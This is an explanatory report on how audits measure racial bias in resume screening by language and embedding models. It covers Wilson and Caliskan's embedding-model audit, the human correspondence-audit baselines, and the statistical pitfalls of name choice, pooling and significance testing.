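# Racial bias in resume screening by language models and embedding models: what audits have found and how they measure it

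## How models rank resumes and how audits test them for racial preference

In resume screening, an employer narrows its applicants to those it will interview. The work is mostly reading and comparing documents. Language models, which are software that has learned from a very large body of text to predict or represent text, can do this cheaply. US law forbids employers to choose by race. A resume rarely states the applicant's race, but it nearly always includes a name, and some American first names belong almost entirely to Black people and others almost entirely to White people. A model may therefore treat two otherwise identical resumes differently because one is headed Lakisha Washington and the other Emily Walsh.

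Researchers test for racial preference by changing the name on a resume and recording what the model does. In audits published since 2024, some models favour White-associated names, some favour Black-associated names, and some show no preference that the test could detect. These results differ partly because the models differ, but a good deal of the variation comes from the task the researchers set, the names they picked and how they counted the results.

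### Embedding models and generative models

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, called a vector. Training moves the vectors of related texts, such as a search query and a document that answers it, closer together and those of unrelated texts further apart. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) treats resume screening as a search problem. In this approach, called retrieval-based screening, the query is the job description with a short instruction attached, and the documents are the resumes. The software computes a match score for every resume, sorts the resumes by score and passes on only those at the top.

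The match score is the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two vectors point the same way. For a job description with vector a and a resume with vector b, it is

cosine similarity = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

where the length of a vector is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A score of 1 means that the two vectors point in exactly the same direction. Real embeddings run to hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show how a name can decide the outcome. Suppose the job description has the vector (3, 4), which has length 5.

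| Resume | Vector | Length | Cosine similarity to the job description |
|---|---|---|---|
| First applicant | (4, 3) | 5 | 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96 |
| Second applicant, original name | (5, 12) | 13 | 63 ÷ 65 = 0.97 |
| Second applicant, new name | (7, 24) | 25 | 117 ÷ 125 = 0.94 |

The second applicant ranks first under the original name. The name is part of the text, so changing it shifts the vector a little, and in this invented case the shift drops the resume below its rival. If the employer interviews only the top-ranked applicant, the name determines who gets the interview. Resumes are ranked against each other rather than against a pass mark, so small differences in score can change the order. Even meaningful differences can be small. Wilson and Caliskan found that resumes from the same occupation as the job description scored on average only 0.0437 higher than resumes from other occupations.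 A name can therefore have a tiny effect on scores and still move people in and out of the shortlist. To detect this effect, an auditor can run a top-share test, which compares each group's share of the top-ranked resumes with its share of the pool.

A generative model answers in text. Someone writes an instruction (the prompt), adds the job posting and one or more resumes, and asks for a score, a yes or no, or a ranking. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, use a very simple version. They tell the model to act as a hiring manager, give it the posting's firm, job title, location and date, along with one candidate's profile, and ask for a one-word answer, yes or no, on whether to offer a phone interview. They set the model's temperature, which controls randomness in its output, to zero so that the same input should produce the same answer each time.

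When a generative model judges each candidate alone, a name can change the answer only for candidates near the border between yes and no. If the model accepts nearly everyone, few candidates are near that border, and the measured preference will be small whatever the model associates with the names. A prompt can instead ask the model to rank several resumes against each other, but only as many as fit in the prompt. Wilson and Caliskan prefer embeddings partly because generating text takes more computing and partly because generative models' answers can change with details of the prompt that are irrelevant to the task. They concede that embeddings may also be sensitive to such details. An employer can also use an embedding search to shorten the list and then a generative model to judge the remaining candidates. An audit of the generative model alone would miss anyone the search had already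 dropped.

Screening resumes with language models is probably common, but published figures don't establish what percentage of employers do it. Wilson and Caliskan repeat an estimate that 99% of Fortune 500 companies, the largest US firms by revenue, use some sort of AI assistance in hiring decisions. Webster (2025), in *Fairness Is Not Enough*, cites a figure that over 90% of human resources leaders report using some form of AI in their work. According to Gao and colleagues, virtually all Fortune 500 companies use screening software from Workday, which now faces a discrimination suit from job applicants. All of these figures are second-hand, and none measures resume screening by language models specifically. "AI in human resources" includes chatbots that draft job advertisements, and a company that licenses a vendor's software may not use every feature. Figures for the largest firms also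 leave out small employers who paste a few resumes into ChatGPT, a use that researchers had already observed in ChatGPT conversations in 2023.

### The correspondence audit and its human baselines

Researchers test these models with correspondence audits, a method that predates the models. They submit matched applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name, and compare the outcomes. Economists developed the method because ordinary employment data don't include everything the employer saw, so a researcher can't be sure that two applicants were equally qualified. Some earlier researchers had sent pairs of trained actors, one Black and one White, to real job interviews. Critics objected that no two people match in every respect, and that the actors knew the study's purpose and might behave accordingly. Correspondence audits avoid both problems by using written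 resumes instead of actors.

Bertrand and Mullainathan reported the best-known experiment in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004). They took real resumes from job-search websites, removed the names, and swapped schools and employers between Boston and Chicago so that the resumes no longer resembled those of the actual job seekers. Then they answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, administrative, clerical and customer service jobs. For most advertisements, they sent two stronger and two weaker resumes, and randomly gave a Black-associated name to one of the stronger resumes and one of the weaker ones. They set up voice mailboxes and counted the employers who called or wrote back to offer an interview.

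Of the 4,870 resumes, those with White-associated names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black-associated names 6.45% of the time, a rate about 50% higher for White-associated names. A White-associated name increased callbacks by as much as an estimated eight extra years of experience would. A better resume also helped applicants with White-associated names more. Their callback rate rose from 8.5% to 10.8%, while the rate for applicants with Black-associated names rose from 6.2% to 6.7%, an increase that could be due to chance.

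For 83% of the advertisements, no applicant got a callback. Employers favoured the White-named applicants for 8.4% of advertisements and the Black-named applicants for 3.5%. The average gap therefore came from a minority of employers, some of whom favoured the Black-named applicants. In audits of models that answer yes or no, most name changes likewise leave the answer the same, so the result depends on the few pairs in which it changes.

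The second baseline, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), is much larger. Kline, Rose and Walters sent 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 of the largest US companies. They aimed for 125 jobs per company, each in a different county, and sent each job up to eight applications in Black–White pairs. Employers contacted 25.1% of the White-named applicants within 30 days and 23.0% of the Black-named ones. Kline, Rose and Walters report a raw difference of 2.0 percentage points. After adjusting for other resume details, they report a difference of 2.1 points, or 9% of the Black contact rate.

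Later papers do not always repeat that figure correctly. Gao and colleagues quote it as 1.6 points and describe it as a gap within employers and occupations, but the abstract and main regression of Kline and colleagues both support 2.1. The difference matters when comparing models with humans, because a model with a gap of about 2 points matches the human baseline of 2.1 but would appear to exceed a baseline of 1.6.

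Kline and colleagues also found that the racial gap varied widely between companies. Its standard deviation across firms was 1.9 percentage points, nearly as large as the average gap, and the worst fifth of firms accounted for almost half of the contacts that Black-named applicants lost. Auditing one language model is more like auditing one of those firms than surveying the labour market, so there is no particular reason to expect another model to behave the same way.

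Models are easier to audit than employers. An auditor can give a model the same resume under two different names, whereas a recruiter who received both copies would be suspicious. The auditor can also repeat the test thousands of times at little cost. Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 pairs for each model they tested. With samples that large, even a gap of less than half a percentage point can be statistically significant, so auditors need to consider the size of a gap separately from its significance.

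### Measuring the difference

The callback gap is the selection rate for White-associated names minus the selection rate for Black-associated names, in percentage points. If an auditor gives a model 1,000 resumes twice, once under each kind of name, and the model accepts 300 of the White-named versions and 280 of the Black-named ones, the rates are 30% and 28% and the callback gap is +2 points. A positive gap is pro-White, and a negative gap is pro-Black.

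The impact ratio divides one group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. In the same example it is 28 ÷ 30, or 0.93. If a stricter model accepts 50 of the White-named resumes (5%) and 30 of the Black-named ones (3%), the callback gap is still +2 points, but the impact ratio is 0.60. The two human experiments likewise have similar callback gaps but different impact ratios.

| Experiment | White-associated names | Black-associated names | Callback gap | Impact ratio |
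|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 9.65% | 6.45% | +3.2 points | 0.67 |
| Kline and colleagues | 25.1% | 23.0% | +2.0 points (2.1 adjusted) | 0.92 |

The two studies' results look like a severe problem and a mild one when expressed as ratios, but their percentage-point gaps are closer. Kline and colleagues attribute most of the difference in ratios to their high overall contact rate, almost three times that of the earlier study, and note that other recent US experiments found gaps of 2.4 and 2.6 points. They add that very large employers may also discriminate less.

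Either measure can mislead when used alone. The callback gap doesn't account for how few applicants are selected, which is a serious flaw when a screener advances only the top few resumes from a large pool. The impact ratio can obscure a disparity when a screener accepts most applicants. If a model accepts 98% of White-named applicants and 96% of Black-named ones, the ratio is 0.98, but the Black-named applicants are rejected twice as often.

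An impact ratio below 0.8 is the usual warning sign, a threshold that comes from US employment law. Under the four-fifths rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), federal agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a procedure works against a group whether or not anyone intended it. The rule is a rough screen for deciding what to investigate. Taken together, the employers in the 2004 experiment fail it and those in the 2022 experiment pass, although the 2022 study found statistically significant discrimination. The National Law Review reported that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces the law on job discrimination, planned to rescind its guidelines containing the rule, with final action projected for November 2026 and effect from January 2027. Auditors can still use 0.8 as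 a benchmark if that happens.

### What a name signals

All of these figures describe responses to names. Whether they also describe responses to race depends on how well the researchers chose the names.

Researchers can choose names from records. Bertrand and Mullainathan went through Massachusetts birth certificates from 1974 to 1979 and picked the names with the most lopsided racial distribution. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they would guess for each name, with 30 respondents per name. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black in the birth records, because many people did not perceive them that way. Kline and colleagues started from the same list and added names from North Carolina speeding tickets, keeping those for which more than 90% of bearers were of one race. Researchers can also use voter files, because some states record the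 race that voters give when they register.

Audits can instead choose names by the race people perceive in them. *Signaling Race, Ethnicity, and Gender with Names* (Elder and Hayes, 2023) provides ratings of perceived race for 1,000 first names and 21 last names. Wilson and Caliskan used this database in their audit and gave every applicant the surname Williams, which is about equally common among Black and White Americans in absolute numbers, so that only the first name signaled race.

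Records of who has a name and ratings of how people perceive it don't directly show what a language model associates with it. The model learns those associations from its training text, where some names are far more common than others, and a name's frequency can affect the outcome by itself. A name that nine in ten Americans would perceive as Black might be so rare in the training text that the model has learned little about it.

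Names also convey things besides race, most notably social class, which has been studied the most. Among Black girls born in Massachusetts between 1970 and 1986, 70% had a mother who had finished high school, but the average for the Black female names in the 2004 experiment was 61%. The White names tended to come from better-educated families. Employers who cared only about class could therefore have produced some of the gap. Bertrand and Mullainathan tested this by comparing names within each group of the same race and sex, and found that names from better-educated families did no better and, if anything, slightly worse. Kline and colleagues likewise detected no effect of the particular first name among names of the same race and sex.

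That is fair evidence that class did not drive the human results, but it does not rule out a class effect for every name list. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class* (2022), Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues based that conclusion on five survey samples totalling about 11,500 people. Elder and Hayes had people rate 336 of their names on 26 social and personal traits, and the ratings varied widely even among names of the same race and gender. *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names* (2017) used data from an audit study to defend the practice. The dispute is largely about degree, and it matters most for audits that use a handful of names, where one or two odd choices can shift the average.

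A less obvious problem is that names can also signal age. The classic lists come from people born between 1974 and 1979, who turned 47 to 52 in 2026. Todd, Jill and Tyrone were ordinary names for a young applicant in 2001, but on an entry-level resume today they may suggest someone older, and this effect may not be equally strong for the Black and the White names. Gao and colleagues used these lists for entry-level postings, although they kept the stated age the same within each pair.

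Some names also suggest foreign birth or a religion. In the 2004 experiment, the Black-associated names with the lowest callback rates were Aisha (2.2%) and Rasheed (3.0%), both of Arabic origin. These low rates could be due to chance, since each female name appeared on only about 200 resumes and each male name on about 70, so they don't establish a penalty for seeming foreign or Muslim. Jamal, also an Arabic name, had a higher callback rate than the average for Black men.

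A model might rank an applicant named Lakisha lower because of her race or because of the class it associates with her name. She loses the interview either way, but the distinction matters a great deal to the claim that the model has a racial preference. Audits usually address this by using many names and checking whether the result holds across them.

Name-swap audits have two other limits that testing more names would not fix. Many Black Americans do not have a distinctively Black name, so the measured penalty is not the penalty the average Black applicant faces. A name swap also leaves the rest of the resume unchanged, including the postal code and the university, which Webster lists among the details that can stand in for race. A model could ignore names and still rank graduates of historically Black colleges lower, and an audit that changed only the names would not detect this.

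## The University of Washington audit: ranking resumes and counting who reaches the top

Wilson and Caliskan, of the University of Washington, studied whose resumes come up first when an employer searches for candidates. They put 80 different names on each of several hundred resumes, had embedding models rank all the copies against job descriptions, kept the top 10% and counted the names by race. A lopsided count is hard to interpret, and its meaning depends partly on details unrelated to race, such as how many resumes an occupation had.

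### The resumes and the names

Resumes contain private information, and job advertisements disappear once someone fills the post, so other researchers often can't repeat an audit that uses newly collected documents. Wilson and Caliskan took both from public datasets on Kaggle, a data-sharing website. The two datasets labelled jobs differently, so Wilson and Caliskan ran the job titles through a US government tool that assigns standard occupation codes to free text. They dropped documents that the tool coded with less than 60% confidence, removed duplicates, and kept the occupations with at least 20 resumes and 20 job descriptions. That left 554 resumes and 571 job descriptions in nine occupations.

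The occupation coding is a weakness. An outside evaluation rated the tool's accuracy as only fair to good for codes of up to four digits, and Wilson and Caliskan sorted by the first five digits. Some of the people classified as designers may well have other occupations. Wilson and Caliskan acknowledge that this limits what anyone can conclude about a particular occupation.

Wilson and Caliskan took resumes without names and added a first name and the surname Williams to the top of each. They used 20 first names for each group (Black women, Black men, White women and White men), all from Elder and Hayes's database of perceived race. The database had the fewest names for Black men, so they started there and chose the 20 most distinctive, a third of those available. Distinctiveness here is the gap, on a five-point scale, between a name's ratings for its most likely and second most likely race.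 Tyrone scores 1.72, but Jackson, which is also on the list of Black men's names, scores 0.67. *Small Changes, Large Consequences* (Seshadri, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses names from a list based on North Carolina voter records, and that list has Jackson as a White man's name.

Wilson and Caliskan then chose the other names by how often they appear in Dolma, a public collection of text for training language models. The Black women's names are about as common there as the Black men's. The White names are about 5.5 times as common as the Black names, to reflect the larger White population of the United States. They also prepared a second set of White names that were no more common than the Black names, which produced a very different result.

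### The three models

All three embedding models were built from Mistral-7B, a generative model that learned by predicting the next piece of text. A model trained only to do that is good at continuing a document but isn't built to compare two documents. The embedding models therefore went through a further stage, called contrastive training, which brings the vectors of related texts together. Each training example has a query, a text that suits it and some texts that don't, and the software adjusts the model slightly so that the suitable text scores higher than the others. After many examples, closeness between vectors works as a measure of relevance, even for kinds of text that weren't in the training data. An employer can therefore use such a model to match resumes to jobs without training it on any hiring decisions.

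The name on a resume should not affect how well the resume matches a job description, since job descriptions rarely name anyone. But contrastive training on general text does not mark names as irrelevant, so it does not guarantee this. In ordinary search, a name is often the most useful word in the query, because someone who types a person's name wants pages about that person.

E5-mistral-7b-instruct (e5) was trained on both human-written and machine-generated examples. SFR-Embedding-Mistral is e5 with further training on searching, classifying and grouping texts. GritLM-7B was trained without machine-generated examples, on both the contrastive task and next-word prediction, so it can also write text. In April 2024, these were the best open models of their size at document retrieval, according to a standard benchmark. Wilson and Caliskan chose models with similar designs to see how much the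 results could vary among them.

None of the three models is a hiring product. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, a summary for the Brookings Institution, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) suggest that open models could approximate the behaviour of proprietary systems, since some of those also run on language models. That is plausible for vendors that build on one of these three models, but a guess for others. The variation even among these related models is a reason for caution.

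### From match score to shortlist

Wilson and Caliskan wrote ten versions of the instruction that goes with each job description, with ChatGPT supplying alternatives for the words "job description" and "resume". The first reads "Given a job description, retrieve resumes that satisfy the requirements". They scored every resume under all ten and took the average:

match score = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s₁₀) ÷ 10

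where s₁ is the cosine similarity between the resume and the job description under the first instruction, and so on. Averaging keeps one odd phrasing from deciding the result. An employer would probably use a single instruction, so rankings in practice would be more erratic than those in the audit.

Wilson and Caliskan cut each resume off after 1,300 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, to reduce computation. The average resume was 1,154 tokens long, so many fit within the limit. Longer ones lost their endings but kept the name, which comes first.

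Before adding any names, the researchers checked that the scores measured something relevant to hiring. For every model and occupation, resumes scored higher against their own occupation's job descriptions, by the small average margin of 0.0437 mentioned earlier, so the models can distinguish an accountant's resume from a teacher's. The bias tests did not require this ability, because each job description was used to rank only the resumes from its own occupation. This is clear from the number of resume–job pairs, which Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), who re-analysed the same data in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, give as 39,814. That is exactly the sum, over the nine occupations, of resumes multiplied by job descriptions. The check does not show whether the models rank a good accountant above a mediocre one, which is what an employer would need them to do.

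Testing each resume under 80 names turns those pairs into about 3.2 million comparisons per model. For each job description, Wilson and Caliskan sorted all the named copies in the occupation by match score and kept the top 10% as a shortlist. Half of the copies had White-associated names and half had Black-associated names, so a model that ignored race should fill about half of the shortlist from each group.

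The audit ranks 80 copies of every application together as a shortcut, although no employer receives such a pool. An auditor could instead give each applicant one name at random, rank the pool, and repeat this thousands of times with different names. Ranking all the copies at once gives roughly the average of those repetitions with much less work.

### The test, with numbers

Secondary school teachers are the smallest group in the audit, with 20 resumes. Under 80 names these make 1,600 copies, and the top 10% is 160. If race makes no difference, the expected count is 80 for each race. The top-share test measures how far the actual counts are from that, using a statistic called chi-square:

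chi-square = (White count − 80)² ÷ 80 + (Black count − 80)² ÷ 80

If the shortlist has 93 White-named copies and 67 Black-named ones, each count is 13 away from an even split of 80, so chi-square is 169 ÷ 80 + 169 ÷ 80, or 4.2. The usual cut-off for two groups is 3.84. A race-blind process that filled each place independently would exceed it about one time in twenty, so by convention 93 to 67 counts as a significant difference. Replacing one White-named copy with a Black-named one makes the split 92 to 68 and lowers chi-square to 3.6, which is not significant.

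When the two groups are equally large in the pool, the formula simplifies to

chi-square = (difference between the two counts)² ÷ number selected

To be significant, the difference therefore has to exceed about 1.96 times the square root of the number selected. If the shortlist is four times as long, the difference has to be only twice as large, so it can be half as large as a percentage of the list. Accountants and auditors have 133 resumes, so the shortlist for each job description contains 1,064 copies. A split of 564 to 500, or 53% to 47%, is enough to be significant. For the teachers, the split has to reach 58% to 42%.

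The same arithmetic gives the smallest significant split for one job description in each of the nine occupations. The impact ratio in the last column is the smaller count divided by the larger.

| Occupation | Resumes | Job descriptions | Selected per description | Smallest significant split | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary school teachers | 20 | 52 | 160 | 93–67 | 0.72 |
| Human resources workers | 22 | 27 | 176 | 102–74 | 0.73 |
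| Miscellaneous engineers | 28 | 112 | 224 | 127–97 | 0.76 |
| Chief executives | 49 | 33 | 392 | 216–176 | 0.81 |
| Marketing and sales managers | 51 | 81 | 408 | 224–184 | 0.82 |
| Miscellaneous sales workers | 52 | 20 | 416 | 228–188 | 0.82 |
| Designers | 87 | 55 | 696 | 374–322 | 0.86 |
| Miscellaneous managers | 112 | 92 | 896 | 478–418 | 0.87 |
| Accountants and auditors | 133 | 99 | 1,064 | 564–500 | 0.89 |

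The number of resumes in each row determines how small a gap the test will flag, and that number depends on what the Kaggle dataset contained and what the coding tool could classify. The test counts an accountant shortlist with an impact ratio of 0.89 as biased, even though it would pass the four-fifths rule. A teacher shortlist of 92 to 68 has a ratio of 0.74, which would fail that rule, but the test counts it as unbiased.

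### Significant gaps and large gaps

The test can show that a gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but neither the test nor a count of significant tests measures the gap's size. Wilson and Caliskan, who ran the audit, blur this distinction in their Brookings summary. They write that only 6.3% of the race tests showed equal selection rates, but those are the tests that failed to detect a difference, and a 92–68 split would be among them. They also write that Black men's names, compared with White men's, "were selected 0% of the time". Read literally, this means that no resume with a Black man's name made the shortlist. The figure actually means that no test found a significant preference for Black men's names over White men's.

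Wilson and colleagues themselves criticise the 2024 results on these grounds. They point out that a statistically significant preference could reflect a modest disparity or an extreme one in which White candidates take every place. They found the same problem across research on fairness in hiring software, where 21 of 28 sets of results gave a single figure with no indication of how much it varied.

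They addressed this by computing the impact ratio for each ranking separately. For GritLM, with White men and Black men competing for the top 50 places, the ratio averaged 0.763. It fell below 0.8 in 55% of the rankings, and the lowest value was 0.042, which means one group got 48 places and the other got 2. This is clearly better than counting significant tests, because it shows how widely the ratio varied between rankings, which the earlier percentages did not show.

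The new figures still need to be compared with what chance would produce. Wilson and colleagues divided the lower selection rate by the higher one, whichever group each belonged to, so a chance imbalance in either direction lowers the average ratio. If a coin toss decided whether each of the 50 places went to a White man or a Black man, the ratio would average 0.81, and 48% of the lists would fall below 0.8. This comparison is rough because a real ranking doesn't place the copies by coin toss, but it suggests that a good part of the 55% could come from chance imbalances in short lists.

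Wilson and colleagues also tried a stricter cut-off, based on statistical significance, and 21% of the rankings fell below it. They set it at a ratio of 0.666 because they took 30 to 20 to be the smallest significant disparity among 50 candidates. That would be correct if 30 out of 50 White candidates and 20 out of 50 Black candidates got through, but when two groups share 50 places, 30 to 20 gives a chi-square of only 2.0, which is not significant. The smallest significant split is 32 to 18, a ratio of 0.56, so at most 21% of the rankings had a significant gap.

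### How 571 job descriptions became 27 tests

Wilson and Caliskan report 27 tests for race, one for each combination of model and occupation. But each model produced a separate ranking for each of the 571 job descriptions. They must have combined the rankings within each occupation, but they don't explain how.

If the researchers added up the selections from all 99 accountant job descriptions and ran a single test, a "biased" verdict would reveal very little about the size of the bias. The test would cover 105,336 selected copies, so a split of 52,987 to 52,349 would be statistically significant. That is 50.3% against 49.7%, an impact ratio of 0.99, which no employer or applicant would notice. For the teachers, a pooled split of 4,250 to 4,070 would be enough.

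Some evidence suggests that Wilson and Caliskan did not pool. They state that every bias test had at least 160 resumes, the number selected for one teaching job, whereas even the smallest pooled test would have had several thousand. Wilson and colleagues describe the 2024 results as averages of measures computed for each job description. If Wilson and Caliskan averaged the gaps and compared the average with the threshold for a single ranking, the table above shows roughly what they counted as significant, and their verdicts deserve more weight.

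Wilson and Caliskan report a preference for White-associated names in 85.1% of the 27 tests, a preference for Black-associated names in 8.6%, and no significant difference in 6.3%. These percentages don't correspond to whole numbers of tests, since 8.6% of 27 is 2.3. Their gender percentages do, at 14, 3 and 10 tests. The race percentages are close to 69, 7 and 5 out of 81, which would make sense if they had run the 27 tests at three different shortlist lengths. The paper mentions more than one threshold but still describes the total as 27.

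Seshadri and colleagues later applied the same test to other embedding models, with and without pooling, and found far more failures with pooling. They attribute the increase mainly to the test's sensitivity. They note that lengthening the shortlist also increases the sample size, which can make a non-significant gap significant.

### Eighty copies of one resume

The chi-square test also assumes that the selected resumes are independent. But the 160 selected copies for a teaching job come from at most 20 resumes and 80 names, so many are near-duplicates. Wilson and Caliskan defend their sample by noting that a chi-square test needs at least five observed values and that they had many more. That rule concerns the formula's accuracy for small counts, and meeting it does not make near-duplicate observations independent.

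The duplicates can make the chi-square test either overstate or understate the evidence for a gap. Suppose the 20 resumes differ a lot and the names barely matter. The 160 places then go to all 80 copies of each of the two best resumes. Each resume has 40 White-associated and 40 Black-associated names, so the split is exactly 80 to 80. Because the design keeps the counts nearly equal in this case, a significant gap would be stronger evidence than the chi-square value suggests.

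If the resumes are nearly interchangeable and the names decide the order, the eight highest-scoring names fill all the places, with 20 copies each. If race is irrelevant, those eight names are in effect a random draw from 40 White-associated and 40 Black-associated names, which splits four to four only 29% of the time. The next most even split, five to three, puts 100 copies against 60 and gives a chi-square of 10, far above the cut-off. A model with no racial preference would therefore fail the test 71% of the time instead of 5%.

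Real rankings fall between these extremes. Adding job descriptions doesn't solve the problem, because a name that happens to suit a model will tend to do well for every accounting job. Ninety-nine descriptions produce 99 times as many selections, but from the same 80 names. The re-analysis by Wilson and colleagues probably has a similar weakness. They used a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws random samples from the results and records how much the answer varies, to estimate that between 54.1% and 56.7% of rankings fell below 0.8. An interval that narrow implies about 5,700 separate rankings, which is close to 571 job descriptions multiplied by ten instruction wordings. But rankings of the same resumes for the same job under slightly different instructions mostly repeat each other, so the true uncertainty is likely larger.

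An auditor can avoid this by comparing matched pairs, as Gao and colleagues do, and counting only the pairs in which changing the name changed the model's answer. In their gender test of GPT-3.5-turbo, 1,750 such pairs favoured the man and 827 the woman. For a ranking, the auditor can bootstrap whole names instead of single copies. If the gap shrinks or vanishes when a few names drop out of the sample, it was due to those names.

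Wilson and colleagues interpret the 85.1% as the chance that White candidates will rank above equally qualified Black ones. That interpretation requires the 27 tests to be a fair sample of the rankings employers might run. The tests cover three related models, one of them trained directly from another, and all use the same 80 names. If the models were race-blind and the test's assumptions held, one or two of the 27 tests would be significant by luck, so that kind of luck can't explain the result. But tests that share names can agree because of race or because of any other difference between the White and Black names. One such difference is how common the names are, since Wilson and Caliskan chose White names that were 5.5 times as common as the Black ones.

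## The University of Washington audit: what it found and why name choice reversed it

With their main set of names, Wilson and Caliskan found a preference for White-associated names in 85.1% of their race tests and for Black-associated names in 8.6%. In their gender tests, they found a preference for men's names in 51.9% and for women's names in 11.1%. These results come from three embedding models that were current in early 2024, and they depend heavily on the choice of names. When Wilson and Caliskan replaced the White names with less common ones and kept the same Black names, they found a preference for Black-associated names in 14 of the 27 race tests and for White-associated names in 6.

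### What the percentages count

Each percentage is the share of tests in which a model shortlisted significantly more of one group's names. The press coverage mostly left this out. The University of Washington's press release, *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024), says the models "favored white-associated names 85% of the time", which a reader could easily take as a statement about applicants. People of Color in Tech's *AI Resume Screening Tools Biased Against Black Male Names, Study Finds* (2024) says the models selected 85% of resumes with White men's names. That can't be right, because the audit shortlisted only 10% of all resume copies, and half the copies had White names. Even a shortlist with no Black names would include only 20% of the White-named copies.

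The 8.6% figure has a different problem, which is that it's higher than the detailed results allow. Black names were favored only with the e5 model, and only for miscellaneous managers and secondary school teachers, which is at most 2 of 27 tests, or 7.4%. Testing at three shortlist lengths wouldn't explain the figure either, since Black names could then be favored in at most 6 of 81 tests, and 8.6% would need 7. The most likely count is 23 tests favoring White names, 2 favoring Black names and 2 showing no significant difference. (23 of 27 is 85.19%, and Wilson and Caliskan round imprecisely elsewhere, reporting 17 of 27, or 62.96%, as 62.9%.) The correction is small and doesn't change the overall pattern.

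Wilson and Caliskan plot the difference in selection rates for every model and occupation but never give the numbers. They mark which differences in average match score are statistically significant, but significance is a poor guide to size. For example, *Fine-Tuning Strategy, Not Just Data* (Yadav, 2026), an audit of embedding models for recruitment, describes a first analysis that treated hundreds of millions of overlapping comparisons as independent. As a result, a difference of 0.0046 in average similarity looked overwhelmingly significant.

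The best available figure for the original resumes is an average impact ratio of 0.763 between White and Black men in GritLM's top 50, from the 2026 re-analysis. A follow-up study, *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), found a much larger gap. It ran the same three models on 16 new occupations, using only men's names and work histories written by ChatGPT. The results favored White candidates over Black candidates in 44 of 48 tests and Black candidates in 3. On average, White candidates took about 83% of the places in the top 10%, an impact ratio of roughly 0.2.

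The follow-up's resumes, however, signalled race through surnames and memberships as well as first names. For example, a Black candidate might be treasurer of the Black Student Union and a White candidate treasurer of the Student Union. The study also used only four first names per race. The 83% is therefore a poor guide to the effect of a first name alone. But real resumes contain such memberships, and a model that scores resumes lower for them would harm the people who list them.

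### Race and gender together

Wilson and Caliskan repeated the tests for pairs of intersectional groups, with 20 names in each group.

| Comparison | Tests won by the first group | Tests won by the second group | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men and Black men | 27 | 0 | 0 |
| White women and Black women | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Black women and Black men | 18 | 4 | 5 |
| White women and White men | 7 | 5 | 15 |
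| All men and all women | 14 | 3 | 10 |

Black men did worst, losing every test to White men and 66.7% of tests to Black women. An audit that compared only Black names with White names would have missed this because it would have averaged the men's large disadvantage with the women's smaller one. Wilson and Caliskan did not compare White men with Black women or White women with Black men.

Some of the Black men's disadvantage may come from particular names. The list of Black men's names includes Abdul, Ahmad and Mohammad, which can suggest a religion or foreign birth as well as a race. These names are also very rare in combination with the fixed surname Williams. "Mohammad Williams" occurs 3 times in the Dolma text collection, whereas "John Williams", also the name of a famous film composer, occurs 643,330 times. Three names out of 20 probably can't account for 27 losses out of 27, but they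 could have widened the gap.

For now, the overall gender figure of 51.9% deserves less trust than the race results. Men's names won 14 tests and women's names won 3, yet women's names did better than men's among both the White and the Black names. Shortlists can produce this pattern, because White names fill most places in the combined list. That list therefore reaches further down the ranking of White names than a list of White names alone would, and men may do better there. But the results for individual models also look backwards. Every test that women's names won came from GritLM, the model that most often preferred Black men to Black women. Swapped labels in the overall gender test would produce similar results. Nothing in the paper confirms such a mistake, but Wilson and Caliskan released their code and data, so others can check.

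This also affects Wilson and Caliskan's theoretical conclusions. They say their results support three hypotheses from psychology about how race and gender combine. One is that the disadvantage of belonging to two groups is not the sum of the separate disadvantages. If it were, and the models favoured men overall, Black women would have come last. Another is that overall gender bias resembles the bias between White men and White women more than the bias between Black men and Black women. The White comparison is closer to the overall result, but the support is weak because that comparison slightly favours women while the overall result strongly favours men.

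### The same Black names against different White names

For the frequency experiment, Wilson and Caliskan kept the 40 Black names and chose 40 new White names to match the Black names' frequency in Dolma. The models then favored White names in 6 of 27 tests (22.2%), down from about 23, and Black names in 14 (51.9%), up from about 2. The other 7 tests showed no significant difference.

The lists at the end of the paper give each name's count in Dolma, and the median count for each group shows how well the matching worked.

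| Group | Median count, main experiment | Median count, matched experiment |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 10.1 million | 1.8 million |
| Black men | 1.8 million | 1.8 million |
| White women | 10.1 million | 1.8 million |
| Black women | 0.5 million | 0.5 million |

Matching names by frequency worked for the men but not for the women. Wilson and Caliskan matched every group to the Black men's names, and the Black women's names are much rarer than those, although the paper describes the two as about equally frequent. In the main experiment, a typical White woman's name was about 20 times as common as a typical Black woman's name, and in the "matched" experiment it was still nearly four times as common. The counts are also rough because they include every use of the word. May, Hope, Grant, Kenya and Virginia all owe much of their frequency to uses that don't refer to people.

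One defense of the main result is that real names differ in frequency. If a model favors common names and Black applicants tend to have rarer ones, Black applicants lose interviews even if the model is responding to rarity, and an employer's selection rates would show the same disparity either way. On this view, matching names by frequency removes part of the disadvantage that the audit set out to measure.

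The weak point in this defence is the figure of 5.5, which is the ratio of White to Black Americans and doesn't measure how common each person's name is. If the larger group used 5.5 times as many different names, no single name would be any more common. An auditor who wanted realistic frequencies could draw names at random from real applicants of each race, so that the ratio came from the data.

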